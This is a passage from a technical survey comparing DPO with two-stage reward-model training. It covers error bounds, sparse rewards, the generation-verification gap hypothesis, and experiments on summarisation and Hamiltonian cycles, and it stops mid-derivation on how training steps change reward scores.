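The two methods learn the values from different data. In stage two, the policy can generate as many responses as the developer has computing power for, and the reward model scores them without more human labels, so this method needs human comparisons only to learn the reward. DPO has to learn both the reward and the values from the comparisons. Stage two can still be difficult because good responses may be rare. With the second reference policy in the example, AC turns up only once in 200 responses, so it takes many samples to discover that C is worth writing.

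Shi and colleagues call the extra learning that DPO requires the "curse of value function". Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues see the token-level structure more favourably. An explicit reward model gives PPO one score at the end of a response, and PPO then has to estimate how much each token contributed to it. A policy trained with DPO has a separate implicit reward for each token, which can help to locate the good and bad parts of a response. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also found that a simple beam search, which extends several likely partial responses at once, meaningfully improved on the base DPO policy's output.

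These two views are compatible. Token-level values are useful, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, but learning them takes data. They also need careful interpretation, as the example shows. The same correct solution gets most of its implicit reward from C in one column and splits it almost evenly in the other, although the true reward is identical. A token's implicit reward measures how much it improves on what the reference policy would have done, so it depends on that policy as well as on the text.

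### How fast the errors shrink

Nika and colleagues compare how the errors of the two methods shrink as the number of comparisons grows. In the case considered here, both classes contain their targets and both methods optimise perfectly on the available data. The reward is linear in $d_R$ known features and lies between 0 and 1, and the policy is log-linear in $d_P$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the loss in expected true reward is of the order

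$$\text{two-stage: } D + \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: } D + \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

The term $D$ is the bias that comes from judging both methods by expected reward alone. It depends on $\beta$, can differ between the methods, and is at most $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy to the policy with the highest expected reward. The formulas leave out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the features. The DPO bound holds only above a minimum number of comparisons, which rises as $\beta$ falls.

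DPO's term shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the two-stage term, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. But DPO's term has $\beta$ in the denominator, so it grows as $\beta$ gets smaller. The table gives both terms for 1,000 features in each model, ignoring everything the formulas leave out.

| Comparisons | Two-stage | DPO, $\beta = 1$ | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
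| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

With 100,000 comparisons, DPO's term is a tenth of the two-stage term at $\beta = 1$, equal to it at $\beta = 0.1$, and ten times as large at $\beta = 0.01$. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so a bound of 1 or more provides no guarantee.

A large $\beta$ increases the bias, so it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, all the others have 0, and the reference policy gives the good response a 1% chance. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal regularised policy raises that chance to only 2.7%, so its expected reward is 0.97 below the maximum even with unlimited data. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy produces the good response more than 99% of the time.

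Nika and colleagues conclude that the best $\beta$ for DPO is of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes DPO's term $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ as well and eliminates its faster rate. The two-stage pipeline can use a $\beta$ close to zero to remove the bias, because its sampling term does not contain $\beta$. The main difference between the bounds is then the number of features. If the policy needs ten times as many features as the reward model, its bound is about three times as large.

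### Two bounds on the same policy

The difference in rates is less meaningful than it looks for another reason. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, and the limits on the size of their weights don't affect the fit, the two classes are isomorphic and both methods return the same policy, however small the dataset. The two formulas then bound the error of a single policy, so they can't both be tight.

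As in the derivation of DPO, a policy's regularised value falls short of the optimum by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. If $\pi$ is the optimal policy for a slightly wrong reward, this loss is approximately the variance of the reward error, over responses from $\pi^*$, divided by $2\beta$. Halving the reward error therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons that cover the responses well, the squared error of a fitted reward is typically of order $d/n$, so the loss is of order $d/(\beta n)$ for either method. The faster rate comes from the KL penalty and is not specific to DPO.

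So any real difference has to come from the number or the structure of the features. To make the optimal policy log-linear, Nika and colleagues assume that the policy's features can express everything the reward's features can, so without redundant features $d_P$ can't be smaller than $d_R$. They expect the two dimensions to be fairly similar when a whole response counts as one choice, and further apart when each choice leads to the next, as in writing token by token. In the second case the policy may need more features because the recursion for $q^*$ mixes the reward with the reference policy's behaviour, and features that can express the reward may not be able to express the mixture.

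Nika and colleagues also argue that language models usually have more features than there are comparisons, which would favour the two-stage pipeline. But if $n$ is below $d_R$, the two-stage term is also above 1, so neither bound guarantees anything, even though the two-stage bound is smaller than DPO's.

The number of features and comparisons doesn't determine accuracy by itself, either. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes an experiment that held both fixed. The researchers froze Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained a separate linear reward layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested all four layers on the same UltraFeedback prompts and responses. Accuracy depended partly on the size of the learned reward gaps and partly on how well the training comparisons connected to the test distribution. The omitted coverage factor in Nika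 and colleagues' bounds plays a similar role.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) goes beyond log-linear policies and gives bounds for neural networks. The bounds separate the limits of the network, the limits of DPO's preference model and the error from finite data. The paper measures success by whether the policy shifts probability towards preferred responses, relative to the reference policy, and not by expected reward, so its rates can't be compared directly with those of Nika and colleagues.

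### When only a few features matter

Two models with the same number of features can need different amounts of data if one target is simpler. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study sparse rewards, which depend on only $k$ of the $d$ features. Someone choosing a smartphone, for instance, may care about the price, the camera and the interface, and ignore hundreds of other attributes.

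The best achievable average squared error in the reward gaps between the compared items is of order $d/n$ without sparsity and $k \log(d/k)/n$ with it. The logarithm appears because the learner doesn't know in advance which $k$ features matter.

Shi and colleagues use this to construct a case in which the reward is sparse and the policy's target is not. A response has two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and its reward is

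$$r^*(a,b) = \beta\big[\, w \cdot \psi(a) + \psi_1(a,b) \,\big], \qquad \psi_1(a,b) = \psi_1(b) + v \cdot \psi(a)$$

Here $\psi(a)$ is the list of $d$ features of the first token, and $\psi_1(a,b)$ is the first feature of the second token in context. The weights $w$ have only $k$ nonzero entries, while $v$ can have $d$. The reference policy's choice of second token doesn't depend on the first.

The second token's feature contains $v \cdot \psi(a)$, which doesn't depend on $b$. A reward model adds this amount to the score when it reads the second token. A policy can't, because at that position it only chooses between different $b$ after the same $a$, and an amount shared by all the options cancels when their probabilities are normalized to sum to 1. The policy can only include this amount at the first token, as part of the value of writing $a$. The first-token weights are therefore $w$ in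 the reward model and $w + v$ in the policy.

With five features, $w$ might be $(2, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ and $v$ might be $(0.3, -0.2, 0.5, 0.1, -0.4)$. The reward model then has to learn only one nonzero weight, while the policy has to learn all five in $w + v = (2.3, -0.2, 0.5, 0.1, -0.4)$.

Shi and colleagues prove that in this construction the reward model's error can shrink at the rate $k \log d / n$, while DPO's shrinks at the rate $d/n$. The optimal policy is in the policy class and the true reward is in the reward class, so the difference comes entirely from limited data. They point out that the gap doesn't exist for models that treat a whole response as a single item, because the reward model and the policy then have the same optimal weights.

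Experiments by Yao and colleagues give a sense of the size of the advantage. According to Shi and colleagues, those experiments showed that an effective reward model on frozen features could use between 4.2% and 7.5% of them. For a model with 4,096 features in its last layer, the figure Liu and colleagues list for LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B, that would be about 170 to 310 features.

| Share of features that matter | $d$ divided by $k \log d$ | $d$ divided by $k \log(d/k)$ |
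|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 7.5% | 1.6 | 5.1 |

By the rate in Shi and colleagues' theorem, DPO would need roughly 1.6 to 2.9 times as many comparisons for the same error. Yao and colleagues' sharper rate raises this to between 5 and 7.5 times. Both calculations ignore unknown constants, which could easily be larger than these ratios. Still, they suggest that the advantage at realistic sparsity is modest, far below the hundredfold reduction in comparisons that sparsity can bring when only a handful of features matter.

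### What the separation depends on

The proof uses an unusual setup in which the second token of every training response is a copy of the first. Shi and colleagues also fix the second-token weights at their correct values in both models, so the models only have to learn the first-token weights. They note that the theorems don't extend directly to three or more tokens, although they expect the same effect there.

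The reward model also needs a special fitting method to reach the rate $k \log d/n$. That rate comes from a search over every possible choice of $k$ features. With 172 features out of 4,096, there are more than $10^{300}$ choices, so nobody can run this search exactly. Developers normally use ordinary maximum likelihood, which doesn't require the weights to be sparse, and its guaranteed error is of order $d/n$, the same as DPO's.

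A practical alternative is an $\ell_1$ penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. Its error bound in the theorem shrinks at the slower rate of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower limit on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2 \log d$, or about 140 million comparisons for 4,096 features. With that many comparisons, the $\ell_1$ bound is about 100 times larger than $d/n$, so it doesn't establish an advantage over DPO. Yao and colleagues prove a faster rate of $k \log d / n$ for the $\ell_1$ method under a further condition on the features, but Shi and colleagues' theorem does not use that result.

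Shi and colleagues' lower limit covers "any estimator" for the DPO model, but only when $v$ is treated as unknown. In fact, $v$ follows from the second token's features, which are available before anyone labels a pair. The reward model already benefits from $v$ through those features. If the policy's weights were fitted as $v$ plus $k$ corrections, there would be only $k$ numbers to find, and Shi and colleagues' lemma for the reward model would give the policy the same rate as the reward model.

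A developer couldn't easily use this trick, because the value of a first token depends on the rewards of everything that might follow, and those rewards are unknown too. But the trick shows where the reward model's advantage comes from. The reward model has no more information about people's preferences than the policy does, but its target depends on only a few features, which a standard penalty can exploit. The policy's target is just as simple only after something complicated is subtracted from it.

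The construction also works in reverse. If the reward's first-token weights were $w - v$, the reward model would have a dense target, and adding the value of the second token would leave the policy with the sparse weights $w$. DPO would then be the method that could benefit from a sparsity penalty. This would be a coincidence, because the reward would have to cancel the reference policy's future value almost exactly. But the possibility means that the theorem gives reward models an advantage only if real preferences are simple when expressed as a reward. Shi and colleagues state this as a belief about real-world rewards. Whether judging an answer is simpler than writing one is a separate, empirical question.

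The guarantee for the final policy is weaker than the one for the reward. Shi and colleagues bound the loss in regularised value by about $\sqrt{k\,d \log d / n}$ for the two-stage policy, and show that DPO's loss can be at least of order $d^2/n$. The second expression shrinks faster as $n$ grows, so the bounds prove a gap between the methods only over a limited range of dataset sizes. Ignoring constants, that range exists only if $k (\log d)^2$ is smaller than $d$. With 4,096 features, fewer than about 1.5% of them can matter for the range to exist, well below the reported 4.2%. The gap may well persist outside that range, because the two-stage bound is probably loose.

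### The test with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues also tested whether reward models need fewer comparisons in practice. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on PKU-SafeRLHF, once with labels for which response was better overall and once with labels for which was safer. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons.

As the number of comparisons fell, the explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training pairs, so DPO's weaker result wasn't simply a failure to fit the data.

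This result agrees with the direction of the theory, but it doesn't closely test the sparsity argument. Shi and colleagues describe no sparsity penalty in the reward model's training, and without one the theorem predicts no advantage. Ordinary training may find simple solutions on its own, but the experiment didn't measure how many features either model used. The datasets were also far too small for the lower limit on DPO's error to apply. GPT-2 Large has 1,280 features in its last layer, so the limit would require more than 10 million comparisons.

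The reward model's advantage may have other explanations. The two models process the same responses differently, which can affect their accuracy on new responses even if both targets are equally simple. Both also trained with the same largely untuned settings, including the learning rate, and these may have suited the reward model better. The test compared rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain after policy training.

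A sharper test would keep the true reward fixed and change the reference policy, as in the two-token example. If DPO struggles because it has to learn the values of unfinished responses, the number of comparisons it needs should change with the reference policy, while the number a reward model needs for the same pairs should stay the same.

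## Whether judging is easier to learn than writing

Shi and colleagues proved that learning a reward can take less data than learning the policy it implies, but only for a special two-token construction. Swamy and colleagues argue that this is also true of real preferences, and that it explains why training through a reward model often works better than DPO. They begin by asking how a reward model could help, since it can't add any information to the comparisons it was trained on.

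### The data-processing puzzle

Let $h$ stand for people's true preferences and $\mathcal D$ for the comparisons. The two-stage pipeline uses $\mathcal D$ to fit a reward $\hat r$, then uses $\hat r$ to train a policy $\hat\pi$. The only other inputs are the starting model, which DPO also has, and random sampling, which has nothing to do with $h$. For a given starting model, the data processing inequality therefore gives

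$$I(h;\hat\pi) \;\le\; I(h;\hat r) \;\le\; I(h;\mathcal D)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Generating new responses during training doesn't raise the limit, because the policy produces them and the reward model labels them without any new human judgment.

DPO has the same limit, because its policy also depends on people's preferences only through $\mathcal D$. The inequality doesn't rank the two methods, since either may use less than all the information available. The puzzle comes from combining the inequality with the equivalence theorems, under which both methods reach the same policy if their classes match and optimisation is perfect. If the two-stage method still does better when the classes match as closely as possible, the cause must be something those theorems leave out.

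Two common arguments for reinforcement learning don't apply well to language models. The first is that practice teaches a policy to recover from its own mistakes, as a robot can, but a language model normally can't delete a token it has written. The second is that rewards are simpler than policies, which usually assumes a small class of reward functions. Swamy and colleagues note that developers commonly use reward models at least as large as the policy.

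### A matched comparison on Reddit summaries

Swamy and colleagues trained models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They fine-tuned each model on human-written summaries, then used the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons in two ways. In offline DPO, they trained the fine-tuned model directly on the comparisons. In the two-stage route, they first trained a reward model on the comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, paired the summary the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest, and trained the policy on these new pairs with the DPO loss.

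Both routes use the DPO loss, so differences between DPO and PPO can't explain the results. Swamy and colleagues add that the variance of the reward scores can't explain them either, because the policy's training uses only the winner and loser of each pair.

They call the second route online DPO, but they drew all the samples in one batch before each round of training. By Lanchantin and colleagues' definition, this is offline training on the model's own responses. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether continually refreshing the samples helps.

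GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
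| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 points at the smaller size and 5.9 at the larger when both started from the same model and took the same number of gradient steps. A second epoch of offline DPO made up less than half of the difference. Online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, by 9.6 points at the smaller size and 4.5 at the larger, without any new human labels.

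These figures come from a version of the paper that Swamy and colleagues submitted to ICLR 2026, the machine learning conference where it was published. The first version, from 2025, also varied the number of comparisons and reported a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. The later submission omits that experiment, and its gaps on the full dataset are only about half as large. Both versions find a gap in the same direction, but its size is less certain. With 600 posts, a single run's win rate also has a standard error of about 2 points.

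The first version checked whether online DPO was only exploiting GPT-4o's preferences. It used no outside judge and scored the policies by how well they fit the comparisons and how far they had moved from the reference. An online round improved this score too. Offline DPO never measures the divergence on the policy's own responses, so part of the improvement may have come from the divergence part of the score.

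Besides the pairs, the two routes differ in one other setting. Swamy and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps a model close to its most likely tokens. To match this, they multiplied the model's raw token scores by ten when computing the online DPO loss. A given change in those scores then changes the implicit reward more, so the loss on a pair levels off sooner. The comparison can't separate this effect from the effect of the pairs.

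### Other explanations for the gap

Models may simply learn more from feedback on their own responses. Swamy and colleagues reply that the labels on those responses come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. With enough computing power, one could calculate the optimal policy for that reward without sampling anything. In the first version of their paper, they also prove that a model's own samples add nothing if the preferred response is always a human demonstration, the rejected one is a fresh sample and the loss is linear. The expected update is then the same as in supervised fine-tuning. But the DPO loss isn't linear and computing power is limited, so fresh samples could still help training find a better policy.

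Another possibility is that offline DPO doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference. Swamy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap but didn't close it. They also point out that SimPO, which has no reference policy, performs well on several benchmarks. Their remaining argument, that their own runs used the same regulariser for both routes, is weaker. The same regulariser may work less well on a fixed dataset, so it might not keep both policies equally close to the reference.

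The online pairs might instead make optimisation easier, even if they contain no new information. Filling in extra squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve, although the original clues already determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added prompts from the supervised dataset, which nearly tripled the number of online pairs. The win rate rose only from 56.1 to 56.6 at the smaller size and from 60.8 to 61.2 at the larger. So adding more pairs of this kind helps little beyond about 93,000, but the first 93,000 may still have made optimisation easier.

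Swamy and colleagues also considered whether reward models are better at learning from varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, so they built a narrower dataset in which the supervised model wrote two summaries per post and GPT-4o chose the winner. Offline DPO reached 56.8, online DPO from the supervised model reached 58.8, and online DPO from the offline DPO model reached 65.2. They emphasise the last figure, which is still 8.4 points above offline DPO.

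When both routes started from the supervised model, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because online DPO was now mostly relabelling the kind of summaries that offline DPO had already seen. But writing a summary had not become any easier relative to judging one, so the drop suggests that much of the original gap came from training on other models' summaries. GPT-4o was both the labeller and the final judge, which complicates the comparison because offline DPO learned directly from the judge's own choices.

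The last alternative is that explicit reward models generalise better to new responses. Swamy and colleagues' results support this. Their explicit model predicted held-out human choices better than the implicit reward did and was also better at picking good summaries from a set of samples. But they object that this alternative doesn't explain why two models trained from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons should generalise differently.

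### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Their own answer relies on the generation-verification gap, the idea that checking a solution can be easier than producing one. To judge a route through a maze, for example, one only has to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. But a policy that can produce a good route from anywhere in the maze has to know the right direction in every cell.

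The hypothesis holds only if the reward behind people's preferences is simpler than its optimal policy and the reward model learns simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. Stage one then tends to find a fairly simple reward, and stage two returns a policy that is optimal for it. The pipeline therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all the policies the network can express.

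The second condition matters because the reward model and the policy are about the same size and may be able to represent the same reward functions. If training favoured none of these functions over the others, both methods would need the same amount of data. Swamy and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks trained by gradient descent favour simple functions, though researchers disagree about why.

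DPO presumably favours simple functions too, but the functions it fits are policies. A policy's token probabilities reflect the values of unfinished responses, so a simple reward can have a complicated optimal policy.

This also resolves the data-processing puzzle. The two-stage pipeline adds the assumption that people's preferences follow a simple reward, but it doesn't extract extra information from the comparisons. The assumption can substitute for data if it is correct and can make the result worse if it is wrong.

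### The theorem behind the hypothesis

Let $\mathcal F_{\text{sim}}$ be a set of simple rewards, and let $\Pi_{\text{sim}}$ contain the best policy in $\Pi$ for each of them. As in the simpler equivalence theorem, an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty. If stage one chooses its reward from $\mathcal F_{\text{sim}}$, Theorem 3.1 states that

$$\hat\pi_{\text{RLHF}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{sim}}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_i^w \mid x_i) - \log \pi(y_i^l \mid x_i)\big)$$

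The pipeline returns the policy that direct training would find if its search were restricted to $\Pi_{\text{sim}}$. Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to impose that restriction other than training a reward model first.

The theorem requires $\Pi$ to contain the exact optimal policy for every reward in $\mathcal F_{\text{sim}}$ (realisability). The proof uses the same fact as the derivation of DPO, that a reward and its optimal policy predict the same preference probabilities. The simple reward that best fits the comparisons therefore corresponds to the policy in $\Pi_{\text{sim}}$ that best fits them.

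In the first version of the paper, the policy class only had to contain the optimal policy for the fitted reward, but the log-probabilities of the best policy in $\Pi_{\text{sim}}$ also had to form a reward in $\mathcal F_{\text{sim}}$. The later version places a stronger condition on the policy class, which implies the second condition up to a constant for each prompt.

The theorem's realisability condition is demanding because, according to the hypothesis, simple rewards can have complicated optimal policies, and the network must be able to express all of them exactly. If it can't, stage two has to approximate, and the two sides of the equation can differ.

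The proof works for any set of rewards, even a badly chosen one, and doesn't depend on the rewards being simple. The theorem doesn't show that training finds simple rewards, that people's preferences are simple, or that restricting the search saves much data. In standard learning bounds, the number of examples needed is proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates, so cutting a trillion candidate policies to a million would only halve the examples needed.

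Swamy and colleagues offer some evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. They sampled up to 25 summaries of each post and used a reward model to select the best. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as good as those selected by one of the policy's size, and larger ones brought no clear improvement. Larger policies, however, produced better summaries. Both results could have other explanations. A larger reward model may not help because the number of human labels stays the same, and a larger policy may write better because it learned more from its original training text, which has little to do with how complicated the preferences are.

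The constant gap across dataset sizes in the first version is harder to interpret. If the two-stage approach does better because it needs less data, its advantage should eventually shrink as data accumulates, and Swamy and colleagues agree that it should disappear with unlimited data. To explain the constant gap, they suggest that the reward model may learn more complicated rewards as the dataset grows, each still simpler than its optimal policy. That is possible, but then neither a constant gap nor a shrinking one would be evidence against the hypothesis.

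### Two tasks where the gap nearly disappears

If the hypothesis is right, an online round should add little to offline DPO on tasks where judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways with the smaller model.

First, they made writing easier by asking for summaries of only two words. If a response were a single token, the optimal policy would follow directly from the rewards, with no unfinished responses to evaluate, and two-word summaries come close to this. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, chose the winners, wrote the reference summaries and judged the results on 6,000 posts.

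Second, they made judging harder by using ROUGE-L as the true reward. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference summary. The reward model is not given that reference, so to score summaries accurately it would in effect have to predict what the reference says. A model that could do this could also generate the reference as its own summary.

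| Task and labels | Offline DPO | After an online round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full summaries, human labels | 49.7 | 59.3 | +9.6 |
| Full summaries, GPT-4o labels | 56.8 | 65.2 | +8.4 |
| Two-word summaries, GPT-4o labels | 21.9 | 23.2 | +1.3 |
| Full summaries, ROUGE-L labels (score from 0 to 1) | 0.354 | 0.352 | −0.002 |

Offline DPO does not seem to have reached a ceiling in either case. The two-word model still lost most of its comparisons, and a second epoch of offline DPO raised the ROUGE-L score to 0.358.

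These are the strongest results in favour of the hypothesis, but each has another plausible explanation. Shortening the responses also makes them easier for a dataset to cover. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a five-token limit allows about $10^{23}$ responses, compared with $10^{249}$ for the usual limit of 53. If offline DPO struggles because the dataset misses responses the policy might produce, two-word summaries should reduce that problem too.

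In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model isn't given the text that determines the score, so it may be inaccurate. Under most explanations of why reward models help, an inaccurate one would help little. A better test would use a complicated reward that the reward model can still learn accurately from the available comparisons.

### Verifying without generating

Razin and colleagues challenge the claim, based on the generation-verification gap, that implicit rewards are less accurate because the same network has to both judge responses and write them. If that were the cause, a network that couldn't write correct responses should also be bad at recognising them.

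They prove that this doesn't follow. Suppose every response is either correct or incorrect, and call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. Their Theorem 1 shows that an implicit reward can meet this standard even if

$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \;\le\; e^{\delta/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

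One can construct such a policy by multiplying the reference probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaving the incorrect ones unchanged, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The implicit reward of every correct response is then exactly $\delta$ higher than that of any incorrect one, so the policy ranks every pair correctly. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy writes a correct response once in a trillion attempts, the new policy does so about once in 45 million, which is still too rarely to be useful for generating responses.

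A corollary extends this result to problems of growing size. Razin and colleagues call a policy an efficient generator if its chance of giving a correct response shrinks at most polynomially as the prompt gets longer. If the reference policy isn't an efficient generator, a policy whose implicit reward verifies responses perfectly may not be one either.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Each prompt described a network with at least one such cycle. The preferred response listed the points in an order that formed a cycle, unlike the order in the rejected response. The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models from Pythia-1B on these pairs.

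| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | not applicable | 0 |

The implicit model was slightly more accurate than the explicit one, but its policy generated no correct cycles, even for the networks in its training data.

### Which claim the experiment refutes

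The experiment refutes the claim that an implicit reward can judge well only if its policy can write well. Razin and colleagues don't think it settles the comparison between DPO and two-stage training. They accept that generation-verification gaps may still explain why the two methods produce different policies, but not why their rewards differ in accuracy.

Swamy and colleagues also use their hypothesis to explain why the explicit reward model predicted held-out choices better, arguing that the implicit model had to learn a more complicated function. The Hamiltonian result counts against that explanation, because it shows that a generation-verification gap alone doesn't make implicit rewards less accurate.

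Their claim about policies still holds, partly because the task doesn't create the difficulty they describe. A policy trained with DPO has to learn the values of unfinished responses, but these are easy to learn when the reference policy almost never succeeds. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a partial route that the reference policy would complete correctly once in a million attempts has a value of only 0.002. The policy can therefore assign almost every early choice a value of zero and separate good responses from bad ones in the last few tokens. In summarisation, the reference policy often writes a decent ending, so the policy does have to learn values for early tokens.

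The two-stage pipeline wouldn't solve the Hamiltonian task either. The policy in Razin and colleagues' proof is also the exact optimum of stage two when the reward is $\delta$ for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. With the same $\beta$, even a perfect reward model would lead to a policy that almost never writes a cycle.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how much data each method needs. Both reward models were almost perfect on the test pairs, so the training set was large enough for either. Swamy and colleagues' claim is about scarce data. Repeating the experiment with fewer and fewer pairs would show whether the explicit model stays accurate with fewer pairs than the other needs.

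It's hard to completely separate the accuracy of the rewards from the quality of the policies. If the policy class is flexible enough, each method returns the optimal policy for the reward it has learned, so a two-stage policy can be better only if its reward is better in ways that affect the policy. Razin and colleagues attribute the explicit model's advantage to the fact that the implicit reward relies more on the exact words of a response. If they are right, two-stage training could still produce better policies, but not because judging is simpler than writing.

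### Evidence from 2026

Later work tests the hypothesis only indirectly. *Aletheia* (2026) compares training methods for models that judge computer code. Models trained with GRPO, which uses fresh responses, were better at picking the best of several programs than models trained with offline DPO, by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.65 points at 14 billion. The training signal came from verifiable correctness, so a simple learned reward can't explain GRPO's advantage. Part of the gap at small sizes arose because the DPO models degenerated and gave verdicts that the researchers couldn't parse. The task also isn't pure judging, because the models wrote out their reasoning before each verdict.

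The hypothesis also implies that a reward model should help more on some tasks than on others. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds a clear generation-verification gap for factual knowledge, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training. It cites one earlier study that found no gap on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and another that found models were better at generating than at verifying. If Swamy and colleagues are right, two-stage training should have little advantage over DPO in those cases.

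He, Guo and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge with *Ultra-DPO*, which trains on fresh responses without an explicit reward model. The method keeps the ordinary DPO loss on human comparisons and adds a term that uses the policy's implicit reward to score its own new responses. They report that it beats DPO, several online preference methods and two-stage training with PPO or GRPO.

The added term contributes the following to each update, where $\lambda$ sets its weight, $\beta_1$ scales the implicit reward and $\beta_2$ is the KL penalty on the new responses:

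$$\lambda\,(\beta_1 - \beta_2)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The expectation equals the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference. If $\beta_1$ is larger than $\beta_2$, the term pushes the policy further in the direction it has already moved. If $\beta_1$ is smaller, the term is an ordinary KL penalty. In both cases, the term involves no separate verifier that could be simpler than the policy, so a simpler verifier cannot explain any gain from it.

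An explicit reward model can still help. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, DPO's implicit reward could improve results by selecting among its own policy's summaries, but the explicit model selected better ones. Ultra-DPO's advantage over the usual pipeline could come from extra supervision, since it trains on the human comparisons throughout, while the pipeline's second stage uses only the reward model's scores.

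He and colleagues also tracked an offline DPO run on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. As the policy moved away from the reference, its implicit reward kept getting better at predicting held-out human choices, while the policy's win rate against the reference rose and then fell. A failure to learn to judge the dataset's responses therefore can't explain the decline. He and colleagues attribute it to the growing difference between those responses and the ones the policy was producing.

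## How explicit and implicit rewards generalise

Training a policy, or picking the best of several samples, requires scores for responses nobody has compared. Researchers usually test a reward by its accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. An explicit reward model and a DPO policy can start from the same network and train on the same pairs with the same loss. Any difference in accuracy must then come from training settings or from how each one turns the network's output into a score.

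*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of explicit and implicit reward models, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit model did better in 52% of runs on new pairs from the training dataset, which is about even, and in more than 90% on pairs from other datasets. Across five settings with distribution shift, the implicit reward lost 3% accuracy on average and 7% at most.

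Unlike an explicit reward, DPO's reward adds up a term for every token and measures each term against the reference policy. Swamy and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences with a third model, which adds up the policy's token log-probabilities without a reference. On held-out human comparisons of Reddit summaries, the explicit model was the most accurate, followed by the token-wise model without a reference, then DPO's reward.

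Swamy and colleagues then used each reward for best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, the win rates of the selected summaries settled into the same order as the rewards' accuracies. This happened with samples from both the supervised model and the offline DPO policy. A single match would be weak evidence, because three rewards would match a given order by chance one time in six.

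Their explanation was that an explicit reward model has a simpler function to learn, but the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment casts doubt on this. Razin and colleagues instead studied how a single training step changes the scores of other responses.

### How one training step changes other scores

Both rewards depend on the network's representations, the internal vectors it produces as it processes a text. Razin and colleagues assume that training leaves these fixed and adjusts only the final layer. The explicit score is computed from $h(x,y)$, the representation of the whole prompt $x$ and response $y$.

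Take one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on a pair with winner $y^w$ and loser $y^l$. The explicit score of some other response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ changes by

$$\Delta r(x',y') = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h(x',y'),\; h(x,y^w) - h(x,y^l) \big\rangle$$

The factor $g$ is the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, so pairs it already ranks correctly and confidently have little effect. The rest of the formula raises the score of $y'$ if its representation is closer to the winner's than to the loser's. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a paraphrase of the winner usually gains too, even if the two share no words.

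For the implicit reward, the same step gives approximately

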